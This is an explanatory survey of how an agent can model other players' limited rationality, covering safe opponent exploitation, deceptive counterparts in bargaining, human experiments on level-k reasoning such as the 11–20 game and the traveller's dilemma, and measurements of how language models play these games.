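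Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, treats the model as partly right. Suppose a player has studied an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The player then solves a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p, here 0.75, and otherwise can play as well as it can. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that opens with a coin toss only the opponent can see. If p is 0, the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

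Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response is the best response to the model among strategies whose worst-case loss stays within some limit. So a player can decide how much to risk and adjust p until the response carries that risk. In their poker games, giving up a little profit against the modelled opponent removed most of the possible loss to other opponents. With p set so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 a hand, the response to the weakest program still won 582 from it and lost no more than 45 to any other program tested. They also tested an adaptive player that switched between four prepared responses against two opponents built by other teams. The player earned more than the near-equilibrium strategy when its four responses were restricted Nash responses, but did poorly when they were plain best responses.

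A stricter kind of safety allows no expected loss relative to the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm, in their 2015 paper *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to exploit opponents under this constraint in repeated zero-sum games, which they had at first thought impossible. Their method uses gifts. A gift is an opponent's mistake that earns the player more than the value of the game even while the player is playing safely. The player can then risk only what it has gained from gifts.

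This may allow very little, as a zero-sum version of the sure-6 game shows. If the counterpart gained whatever the agent lost, the game would be worth 6 to the agent, and letting the counterpart decide would put 26 at risk. An agent that had received gifts worth 3 elsewhere could let the counterpart decide with a probability of 3/26, or about 12%. If the agent played only this game, it would never receive any gifts, because the counterpart would never get to choose and so could not make a mistake.

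Two papers add learning to these limits. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), an agent may test moves to learn about its opponent, but every strategy it uses, including those tests, must keep its worst-case expected payoff above a fixed floor. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) ties the amount at risk to the agent's confidence in its model, and checks each strategy by computing exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from it. That calculation is feasible only in games small enough to solve completely. Opponent modelling has progressed more slowly, and Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, still calls its effectiveness in games with hidden information "quite limited".

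### Where these guarantees stop

A restricted Nash response is cautious because a rational opponent in a zero-sum game wants the player to lose. But in the sure-6 game, a rational counterpart gives the agent 10. Suppose the agent models its counterpart as having a lambda of 2 and assumes that the counterpart is rational if the model is wrong. The agent then expects 6.42 if the model is right and 10 if it is wrong, so it lets the counterpart decide, and the less it trusts its model, the more it expects to get. Outside zero-sum games, the agent has to consider what else the counterpart might be if the model is wrong.

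| If the model is wrong, the counterpart is | Confidence needed in a model with a lambda of 2 | Confidence needed in a model of perfect rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | None | None |
| Random | 96.3% | 73.3% |
| Hostile | 98.4% | 86.7% |

Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* handles this wider class of games by giving the agent two separate settings, one for its confidence in a prediction and one for how much risk it will tolerate. This suits an agent acting for a user, because the agent can estimate its confidence from evidence, but only the user can say how much risk is acceptable. If the user accepts a worst-case average payoff of 5 instead of 6, the agent can let the counterpart decide one time in 26. Even against a perfectly rational counterpart, that raises the average payoff by only 0.15.

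The guarantees also weaken when there are more than two players. *Student of Games* notes that it is unclear how well equilibrium strategies would work in such games. A floor on an expected payoff applies only to the average, so an agent that lets its counterpart decide one time in 26 can still lose 20 on that occasion.

### Growing more cautious as predictions fail

The rules so far need a fixed model of the counterpart or a fixed list of types. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a rule that allows for the possibility that the robot's model is incomplete. Its example is a small drone flying across a room where someone is walking. The drone predicts the person's steps with the logit formula, on the assumption that they are taking the shortest route to a known place.

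In most work of this kind, lambda measures how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues, who write it as beta, treat it as a measure of how well the drone's model currently fits her. If she steps around a spilled coffee that isn't in the model, her path looks irrational even though she has a good reason for it. The drone doesn't need to work out the reason. It keeps probabilities for about ten values of lambda and updates them by Bayes' rule after each step. As the low values become more probable, its predictions spread over more of the room. It rejects any position with more than a 1% predicted chance of collision, so it gives her more space.

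The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with two others, one that always gave the drone's model high confidence and one that gave it very little. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people avoided the spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. When people turned towards a goal that wasn't in the drone's model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone finished several seconds sooner.

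The safety guarantee depends on the predicted probabilities being accurate. To save time, the drone also treats the risk at a path's most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path. This can underestimate the risk, though constant replanning partly compensates. Finally, the drone assumes that people don't react to it, which is reasonable for someone crossing a room but not for a counterpart in a negotiation, who watches the agent and adjusts.

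Fisac and colleagues also give older observations less weight, since a person's behaviour may change. This has a drawback in the sure-6 game. Suppose that before each decision the agent allows a 5% chance that the counterpart has switched from careful to random or back. Then even an endless run of good choices never raises the agent's confidence that the counterpart is careful above 94%, so the agent always takes the 6.

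### When a little irrationality changes how rational players act

All these calculations treat the counterpart's choices as evidence of its type, but a counterpart that knows this can choose its behaviour to influence what the agent infers. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how strong this effect can be. If two rational players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, both should defect in the last round. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

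Now suppose that one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance that the other player, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Column's previous move. If a rational Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column knows that Row is not limited to tit-for-tat, and both defect from then on. Row would gain a little in that round but lose the benefits of cooperation in all the later ones. While enough rounds remain, a rational Row therefore plays exactly as a tit-for-tat player would.

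With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, the formulas of Kreps and colleagues imply that even if Column thinks there is only a 5% chance that Row plays tit-for-tat, a rational Row imitates it whenever more than 102 rounds remain. At most about 330 rounds contain any defection, however long the game is, so both players cooperate in at least about 670 rounds of a 1,000-round game. Kreps and colleagues point out that these bounds are loose and that defection may be rarer.

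The result holds even if Column knows that Row is rational, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows it. Row keeps pretending to be irrational in the hope that Column believes it, and Column plays along because both of them profit. The kind of irrationality matters more than its likelihood. If Column is unsure only whether Row enjoys mutual cooperation, and everybody knows that Column would always gain by defecting, both still defect throughout. If each is unsure about the other in this way, cooperation is possible but not certain. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat version experimentally and found that it predicted behaviour well.

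A long record of good behaviour may therefore contain no information about a counterpart's type. In the example, Column's estimate is still 5% after hundreds of rounds of cooperation. However, while many rounds remain, the agent often doesn't need to know the type, because the imitator behaves as well as the player it imitates. The danger comes near the end, when the counterpart has little future business to protect. For example, an agent that has relied on a supplier for years should reassess that reliance for the last order before the contract expires.

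### When a counterpart pretends to be naive

A counterpart that reasons one step further than the agent can exploit the agent's way of learning. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in a 12-round game. In each round, a sender proposes how to divide one unit of money, and both players get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or is a simple bargainer who starts low and raises the offer after a rejection. The receiver should therefore reject a bargainer's low offers to get higher ones, but accept any offer from a random sender, since rejecting it achieves nothing.

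The deceptive sender predicts this and opens with a generous offer. A simple bargainer would rarely do that, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the receiver never treats the low ones as evidence against its conclusion and keeps accepting them. The deceptive sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

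*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar contest in a shop. A seller watches which of two fruits a buyer walks to, infers the buyer's preference, and sets prices accordingly. A buyer who foresees this disguises the preference, and a seller who foresees the disguise learns to give less weight to what the buyer does.

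The receiver's model contains no deceptive sender, so the receiver can't solve the problem by reasoning harder within it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues have the receiver make two simple checks, which are whether the offers look like a typical sequence from any type of sender it knows, and whether its total earnings are in the range it would expect from that type. If no type passes both checks, the receiver stops trusting its model and rejects every offer for the rest of the game. This hurts both sides, but a sender that knows about the threat has a reason to avoid triggering it. In the simulations, deceptive senders had to vary their offers and keep them higher, and the gap between the two sides' earnings shrank.

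Strict checks also flag harmless counterparts. When the researchers tightened the limits, the receiver began to reject senders whose offers really were random, so it earned less. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports the same loss in simulations where overly cautious agents mistook honest partners for deceptive ones.

The sure-6 game shows why a clean record is not enough reason to let the counterpart decide. Suppose the agent adds a third type, a pretender that always chooses well in small matters and then picks the option that makes the agent lose 20. The agent gives this type a probability of 5% and divides the rest between careful and random in the same proportions as before. After four good choices, the pretender's probability rises to almost 10%, because the careful type sometimes makes mistakes in small matters and the pretender never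 does. Letting the counterpart decide now has an expected payoff of only 3.6, and further good choices make the pretender even more likely. The agent can't remove this risk by watching for longer, but it can limit what a pretender could gain by keeping the stakes small.

### Telling a mistake from an unusual goal

If the counterpart picks the option that pays it 4, it may have made a mistake, or it may have wanted the agent to lose 20. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. The paper models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce those actions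 from it, so the observer can't rule out any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring simpler explanations (Occam's razor), doesn't help. Suppose a person pursues a goal fairly well. The explanation that she wants the opposite and always plans against her own wishes predicts the same actions and is about as simple. Some absurd explanations, such as that she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless, are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account is probably more complicated, because it has to describe many separate biases and how strong each one is. Collecting more data wouldn't solve the problem, since the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

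People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring them is hopeless. People must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest.

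The problem is less serious for an agent that only wants to predict its counterpart, because explanations that fit all of the counterpart's behaviour make the same predictions. It matters when the agent wants to treat a confused counterpart fairly, which requires knowing what the counterpart would have wanted, or when the agent has seen only a few choices and the terms change. Suppose the agent offers the counterpart 8 instead of 5 for the option that helps them both. If the earlier choice was a slip by a counterpart with a lambda of 2, the chance of another slip falls from 11.9% to about 0.03%. If the counterpart values the agent's loss at more than 4, the higher offer won't change its choice. The agent can learn from making this offer, provided it assumes that the counterpart's goals stay the same and that its errors become rarer as they lose it more of the payoff.

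## What experiments with people show

An agent that weighs several types of counterpart needs a starting probability for each, but with a stranger it has no past dealings to base these on. For three decades, economists have collected the nearest substitute, data on how people play simple games for money against strangers.

### How many steps people take

Nagel ran the guessing game with groups of 15 to 18 people, who played four rounds for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. When the fraction was two thirds, the 67 players' first guesses averaged 37. Nobody guessed 0, and only 6% guessed below 10. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, the level-1 and level-2 guesses, and at most a tenth matched level 3 or higher. The best guess would have been about 25, so level-2 players came close to the target.

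A guess of 22 doesn't prove that a player is level-2, though. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) point out in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* that different reasoning can lead to the same number. A player might rule out every guess above 66.7, assume that the others choose at random from what is left, and guess two thirds of the resulting average of 33.3.

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game with less room for this ambiguity. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The obvious request for a player who ignores the other is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. The game has no equilibrium in which both players make a fixed request. In the Nash equilibrium, each player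 chooses at random, asking for 15 or 16 half the time.

The table shows what 108 economics students in Tel Aviv requested. None of them had studied game theory. The last column gives the average amount, in shekels, that a player making each request would earn against these students.

| Request | Level | Nash equilibrium | Students | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
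| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

An agent that randomized its requests according to the equilibrium would have averaged 20.3 shekels, barely more than the 20 it could have guaranteed itself. Asking for 17 every time would have earned it 23.

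Afterwards the students explained their choices in writing. Almost all of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described reasoning in steps from 20. Many of those who asked for less said they had guessed, and only one described a fourth step. A very low request therefore suggested a guess, even though a request for 13 would count as seven steps of reasoning in the level-k model.

Arad and Rubinstein tested whether students stopped at 17 because every further step costs a shekel. They used a version of the game in which every number below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels. Players didn't take more steps, and 40% of them chose 19 while only 9% chose 17. Arad and Rubinstein suspect that people stop because they don't expect others to take more than two steps. They connect this to a limit in everyday language, since most people can't follow a sentence that describes four layers of one person thinking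 about what another thinks.

Other researchers, including Lindner and Sutter in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, have repeated the basic result. The level-k explanation of it is less secure, because the model's predictions failed when economists changed the payoffs in five closely related games. It seems safer to conclude that people rarely look more than three steps ahead than that they reason through successive best responses in every game.

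### Simple beliefs or poor reasoning?

A player may guess 33 because of limited ability or because of doubts about the other players. Costa-Gomes and Crawford tried to separate these explanations with a two-player guessing game in which each player has their own range and target. For example, Ann may guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 0.5, while Bob may guess from 300 to 500 and has a target of 0.7. Ann earns more the closer she comes to half of Bob's guess, and Bob earns more the closer he comes to 0.7 times hers.

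If Ann is level-1, she expects Bob to average 400, the middle of his range, and guesses 200. If she is level-2, she expects a level-1 Bob to guess 0.7 × 500 = 350, and guesses 175. A level-2 Bob would guess 0.7 × 200 = 140, but his lower limit is 300, so he guesses 300 and a level-3 Ann guesses 150. This is also her equilibrium guess, so her guess in this game doesn't distinguish a level-3 player from an equilibrium player. Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore had 88 students play 16 such games with different ranges and targets, so that each type of player would produce a different series of guesses. The students changed partners each time, received no feedback, and earned about $41 on average.

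Of the 88 students, 43 matched one type's guess exactly in at least seven of the 16 games. This is very unlikely to be chance, because each guess could take between 200 and 800 values. Twenty of the 43 were level-1, twelve level-2, three level-3 and eight equilibrium players. Most students had to open boxes on the screen to see the targets and limits, which showed the researchers what information they used. After taking this into account and checking for types they might have missed, Costa-Gomes and Crawford classified 55 students with confidence.

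| Type | Students out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Level-1 | 29 |
| Level-2 | 14 |
| Level-3 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 10 |
| Best response to what the other students actually did | 1 |
| Unclassified | 33 |

Only one of 88 students seems to have judged the others accurately, so an agent that knows these results would know more about the group than almost any of its members.

In a separate part of the experiment, 148 people played the same games against a computer. The researchers told each person which rule the computer followed, trained them to work out its guesses, and paid them for responding well. A large majority learned to identify the right guesses, including equilibrium ones, though equilibrium was harder than level-k. The level-1 and level-2 players in the main experiment could therefore probably have reasoned further, but settled for a simple view of their partners. A counterpart with a simple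 view can still respond well once it knows what an agent will do, so an agent that wants to coordinate may gain more by announcing its plan than by predicting how the counterpart would act without the announcement.

However, Costa-Gomes and Crawford let students play only if they passed a test of the rules, and about a fifth of recruits in the main sessions failed or withdrew. Strangers who bargain outside a laboratory don't take such a test first.

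### When payoffs change and the equilibrium doesn't

People sometimes play exactly as equilibrium theory predicts. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) collects games in which this happens and then changes one payoff in each.

In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers have lost identical souvenirs, and each claims between 180 and 300 cents from the airline. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the person who claimed more pays a penalty to the person who claimed less. For any penalty above one cent, each traveller does best by claiming one cent less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. Fifty students played the game with a penalty of 180 cents and again with a penalty of 5 cents. With the large penalty, close to 80% claimed the minimum, and the average claim was 201. With the small one, about as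 many claimed the maximum, and the average was 280.

One step of reasoning accounts for most of this difference. Suppose a level-1 player expects the other traveller to pick any claim from 180 to 300 with equal probability. Raising her own claim by a cent gains her a cent if the other claim is higher, but slightly raises the chance that she pays the penalty instead of receiving it. With a penalty of 5 cents, the gain outweighs the risk until her claim reaches about 290. With a penalty of 180 cents, the risk always outweighs the gain, so she claims 180. With the 5-cent penalty, claiming 300 instead of 290 would cost her less than half a cent on average, so the students who claimed the maximum lost very little by it. The students who claimed 180 when the penalty was large may have reasoned no further than this, so an agent shouldn't take their choice as evidence that they would play the equilibrium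 elsewhere.

Goeree and Holt also tested matching pennies, in which Row wins 80 cents if the players' choices match and 40 if they don't, while Column wins 40 cents if they match and 80 if they don't. Both sides played close to 50-50, as equilibrium theory predicts. When the researchers raised Row's prize for one of the matches, Up and Left, to $3.20, 96% of Row players chose Up. When they lowered it to 44 cents, only 8% did. Equilibrium theory predicts that half of Row players will choose Up in all three versions.

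The Row players were right to abandon the equilibrium. In the $3.20 version, 16% of Column players chose Left, so Up earned Row players 85 cents on average and Down earned them 74. Most Column players also foresaw that the prize would draw Row players to Up, since 84% of them chose Right.

In another of their games, two players each choose how much effort to put into a joint task, and any effort level is an equilibrium if both choose it. People chose much less effort when effort cost more. An agent can therefore often predict people's choices better from the size of a possible loss than from the game's equilibria.

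### Relying on somebody else's self-interest

In the sure-6 game, the agent had to decide whether to trust a counterpart to pick its own better option. Beard and Beil put people in the agent's position in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others* (1994). In one version, the first player could take $9.75, leaving the second player $3, or let the second player choose. The second player could then take $5 and give the first player $10, or take $4.75 and give the first player $3.

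The second players almost always chose the larger amount for themselves, but many first players wouldn't count on it. The payoffs can justify this caution. Compared with taking a sure $9.75, the first player gains 25 cents by trusting a second player who chooses well and loses $6.75 by trusting one who doesn't. Trusting therefore raises average earnings only if the chance of a bad choice is below about 3.6%. If one second player in 20 chooses badly, trusting them earns $9.65 on average, 10 cents less than the sure amount.

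The experiment is also limited because the researchers saw a second player's choice only when the first player had trusted that person, and people may behave better toward somebody who has trusted them.

The first players' caution matters as much to an agent as the second players' reliability, because the agent will often need the other party's trust. A buyer may refuse to pay a deposit on the bicycle even though the seller would plainly gain by completing the sale. The refusal may have nothing to do with what the buyer thinks the bicycle is worth, and offering to take payment on collection could solve the problem.

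### Is a level a stable trait?

If each person had a fixed level, an agent could measure it in one setting and use it in all the others. About half the students in the two-person guessing games followed a single type through many games, which gives some support to the idea that levels are fixed, but those games all had the same structure.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, measured the same people in two families of games, two-person guessing games and games in which each player tried to undercut the opponent. They found no correlation between a person's levels in the two families. A person with a higher level than somebody else in one family was no more likely to have the higher level in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within only one of the families.

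People also adjust to their opponents. In *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels* (2012), Agranov, Potamites and colleagues told players of the guessing game that they faced fellow undergraduates, graduate students trained in economics, or computers that chose at random. Players reasoned more steps when they thought their opponents were more sophisticated. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) found a similar response in a variant of the 11–20 game, where students also asked for lower amounts when the bonus was larger. In Alaoui and Penta's theory, people take another step of reasoning only if it seems worth the mental effort, and may act on fewer steps than they have taken because they expect their opponent to stop earlier.

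A small change to the game can have the same effect as a change of opponent. In a third version of the 11–20 game, Arad and Rubinstein also paid the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11. Hardly anyone asks for 11, so the new rule was almost worthless, but it made 20 look more reasonable. The share of students who asked for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, and the share who asked for 17 fell from 32% to 10%. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups of students probably didn't differ much in ability.

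The level of reasoning a person shows in an experiment is at best a lower limit on what she can do, and we can't tell from her choices alone why she reasoned no further.

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, asked students what they believed others would do, as well as recording their choices. The 394 students played 25 matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner for each match and a 75% chance after every round that the match would continue. At the start of each match, students chose one of ten complete strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting. In the first and last matches, they also estimated how many others would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. A level-1 student should consider all ten strategies equally likely, while a level-2 student should expect others to choose the strategies that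 a level-1 student would.

The estimates distinguished people who made the same choices. One student who always defected was certain that everybody else would too, which fits level 2. Always defecting can also be the best response to ten equally likely strategies, which fits level 1. Another student defected while expecting half of the others to defect and half to play a harsher form of tit-for-tat, which fits neither level.

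Gill and Rosokha allowed for some error when assigning students to levels, and chose the tolerance that put the most students in exactly one level. With that tolerance, 15% of students fitted only level 1 in the first match, 20% fitted only level 2, 35% fitted both, and 31% fitted neither. Many students also responded sensibly to their own beliefs. In the first match, about half chose a strategy that would earn at least 95% of the most they could expect given those beliefs, though only a quarter chose the best one.

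Some stable differences between people remain. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual puzzles were about 9 percentage points more likely to be level-2 rather than level-1. Gill and Rosokha also cite work by Hyndman and colleagues, who found that some people held level-1 beliefs in game after game while others moved between levels. An agent that has seen a counterpart reason one step in a price negotiation can expect something similar in the next price negotiation, but has learned little about how the same person would behave in an auction.

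### What repetition and feedback change

After each round of the guessing game, Nagel wrote all the numbers and their average on the blackboard. In the four groups where the target was two thirds of the average, the averages fell from between 33 and 40 in the first round to between 3 and 17 in the fourth. They fell because players started their reasoning from a lower number each round, not because they learned to think further ahead. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth of reasoning was two steps in every round.

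An agent that used this pattern, multiplying the previous round's average by two thirds twice, would have guessed within 4 points of the target in all four groups in the second round, and within 3 points in the third. A guess of 0 in the second round would have missed by 13 to 19 points.

Nagel's own explanation assumes even less reasoning by the players. Those who found that their number had been too high relative to the previous average tended to cut further in the next round, and those who found it had been too low tended to cut less. About 73% of the changes that followed a losing round fitted this rule.

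Learning of this kind leads to equilibrium only if the feedback pushes people towards it. Goeree and Holt describe an earlier experiment in which people played the traveller's dilemma repeatedly with changing partners, making claims between 80 and 200 cents. The equilibrium claim was 80 cents whatever the penalty. When the penalty was 80 cents, claims in the last rounds averaged 81. When it was 5 cents, claims rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth and stayed above about 190, because people who had just made a low claim could see that a higher one would have earned more. Lindner and Sutter had people repeat the 11–20 game and found little or no learning. Their players came closer to the equilibrium under time pressure, "perhaps coincidentally", so a fast reply that matches the equilibrium isn't good evidence of skill.

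Gill and Rosokha found a shift towards higher levels with experience. When they assigned students who fitted both level 1 and level 2 to the level that better matched their beliefs, the share at level 1 fell from 42% in the first match to 29% in the last, and the share at level 2 rose from 28% to 37%. This may not mean that students reasoned more deeply. In their model, a level-1 player always expects the ten strategies to be equally common, but a student who has watched 24 partners play has good reason to expect otherwise. Nagel allowed the starting point to change with experience and found no increase in depth of reasoning.

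Groups may learn faster than individuals. Kocher and Sutter found that small teams began the guessing game with about the same depth of reasoning as single players but adjusted more quickly to the results. An agent that deals repeatedly with a purchasing department should perhaps update its assumptions sooner than one that deals with a private buyer.

### Which model predicts best

Researchers often choose games that bring out one kind of reasoning, so a model that predicts well in one experiment may do badly in others. A fairer test is to estimate each model on some of the data from many experiments and check how well it predicts the rest. This also penalises models that are flexible enough to fit anything after the fact, which was the complaint against quantal response equilibrium.

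In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) compared how well five models, including level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response equilibrium, predicted people's choices in ten data sets. A model from Stahl and Wilson that combines a limited number of steps of reasoning with quantal errors predicted best, but its estimated parameters didn't make sense as descriptions of how people think. They then searched through variants and found one that had fewer parameters and predicted better. This variant is a quantal cognitive hierarchy model in which the share of level-0 players has its own parameter instead of following from the Poisson formula.

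To find what such models leave out, Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, trained an algorithm on people's choices in games with three actions per player. They then examined the games where the algorithm predicted correctly and the economic models didn't. In these games, people seemed to avoid risk. Suppose one action pays 40 whatever the other player does, and another pays 0, 30 or 100 depending on the other player's action. An ordinary level-1 player, who assumes the other player is equally likely to take each action, takes the second option because it averages about 43. A level-1 player who dislikes risk takes the safe 40. Adding a single parameter for risk aversion to the level-1 model improved its predictions. Letting a simple decision tree choose which of two models to apply to each game improved predictions again on a new set of games.

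In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games and trained a neural network to predict them. The network predicted the decisions more accurately than the leading theories did. To find out why, the researchers built a restricted version whose parts correspond to familiar ideas, such as how precisely a person responds to payoffs and what that person expects the opponent to do.

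The older models estimate one value of lambda and one distribution of levels for all games, while the network can adjust both to each game's payoffs. Zhu and colleagues found that people respond less well to payoffs, and reason less well about the other player, when the game is more complex. A person might choose almost perfectly when one option is better in every case, but close to randomly when she has to compare several mixed outcomes, even if the average difference in payoff is the same. An agent using a single lambda would be too cautious with her in the first case and too trusting in the second.

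These comparisons favour models that combine only a few steps of reasoning with errors, some risk aversion and an adjustment for complexity. But they measure how well a model predicts a population's choices in games that come with a table of payoffs, whereas a seller's agent needs to predict one buyer without such a table.

### Students, small prizes and missing words

Most of the participants were university students, many of them studying economics, and they typically played for a few dollars to about $40. Some evidence comes from outside this group. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the guessing game with a prize of 5,000 kroner, more than 19,000 people entered and their guesses averaged about 33, not far from Nagel's 37. Gill and Rosokha cite a 2026 study in which Han and colleagues found that petrol station managers with higher cognitive skill set higher prices. Han and colleagues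 suggest that these managers foresee that rivals will match a price cut. Both findings suggest that limited reasoning isn't confined to students, but neither shows how many steps people take when they sell a house.

People could reason either more or fewer steps when the stakes are larger. The results on bonus size suggest that people think harder when they can gain more. But important decisions are often complicated, and Arad and Rubinstein expect people to reason fewer steps in games less transparent than theirs.

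Laboratory experiments also remove several reasons a counterpart may look irrational. Experimenters explain the rules and payoffs to everybody, so nobody is misinformed about the price of bicycles or limited to $220. In most of these games the players meet once and can't exchange a word, so they have no reputation to protect and no chance to bluff, explain or apologise. The experiments measure short reasoning and careless choice fairly well, but an agent can't learn from them how often a strange offer from a real buyer has one of these other causes.

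### A starting assumption about a stranger

For a single encounter in which the best action depends on what the other side expects, an agent could start with the proportions that Costa-Gomes and Crawford found: about 33% for level 1, 16% for level 2, 11% for equilibrium play, 2% for the rarer types and 38% for people who fit none of them. Gill and Rosokha, using a very different game and method, also failed to classify about a third of their students. Spreading the 38% over the known types would be a mistake, because the agent would lose its protection against a counterpart that its models don't describe.

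The 11–20 game offers a rough check on these weights. If the agent treats the unclassified people as choosing at random, it should ask for 18. Against the students in Tel Aviv, this would have been the best request in two of the three versions, earning an average of 27.4 and 25.0 shekels. In the basic version it would have earned 20.4, while the best request earned 23.0. This is a respectable result for weights that came from American students playing another game, but the agent would have expected to earn almost 26 shekels in every version. It should trust the weights more for choosing an action than for forecasting its earnings.

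If the counterpart's best option doesn't depend on what anyone else does, the agent can assume that most people will find it. It should allow for more mistakes when the options are hard to compare or nearly equal, and it should still work out how much a rare mistake would harm its user. It shouldn't assume that the counterpart will trust it in the same way.

In the bicycle sale, the stranger probably started from the $260 asking price and thought about how a seller might respond to a lower offer, but probably didn't work out what the agent would infer from the word "final". The agent therefore shouldn't infer much from it.

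## How language models play strategic games

The stranger offering $220 for the bicycle may be a language model. If so, the agent can't rely on the mixture of reasoning levels that Costa-Gomes and Crawford found among students. It can assume that a recent model with a clear belief about its opponent will usually find a good response. How well models form such beliefs by watching an opponent is less certain. If the agent meets several copies of one model, it should expect them to make similar choices, so a wrong guess about one copy will probably be wrong about the others.

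### The classic games, 2023 to 2025

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) had six models play the guessing game, the two-person guessing games and the 11–20 game. They collected 100 answers from each model for each version of a game, or 100 full sets of answers for the two-person games. Three of the six were reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Newer models have since replaced all six.

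The table shows the average level, τ, that best fits each language model's answers under the cognitive hierarchy model. The last row shows τ for people, estimated the same way from earlier data.

| Player | Guessing game, two thirds | Guessing game, 4/3 | Two-person guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.4 | 0 | not tested | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
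| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0 | not tested | 0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning) | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| People | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The reasoning models did better overall, but whether they reasoned more deeply than people depended on the game. Every model scored above people in the standard guessing game and well below them in the 11–20 game. Kader and Lee left GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 out of the two-person games because neither could name the best guess even when given the other player's guess.

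Some of these estimates are very rough. The zero for people in the first column comes from Nagel's 67 players, almost half of whom guessed close to the level-1 or level-2 number. Its margin of error reaches 1.1, and the margin for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same column runs from 0 to 4.2.

The second column, where the fraction is 4/3, is the most useful for an agent. The reasoning is the same, but the numbers climb towards 100 instead of falling towards 0. Even o1-preview dropped from 4.4 steps of reasoning to about one. Kader and Lee suspect that the models' training data mostly covered versions in which the numbers fall. If so, some of the apparent depth came from familiarity with a famous game, and an agent shouldn't expect the same depth from a model that is negotiating the price of a bicycle.

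In a wider comparison, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' depth of reasoning varied from game to game. The study had 22 models play each of 13 games 30 times, then fitted a model in which players reason a limited number of steps and lambda rises in proportion to a player's level. The reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games. But o1's average level was 4.7 in a zero-sum game and 0.1 in a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.1 in the first and 2.7 in the second.

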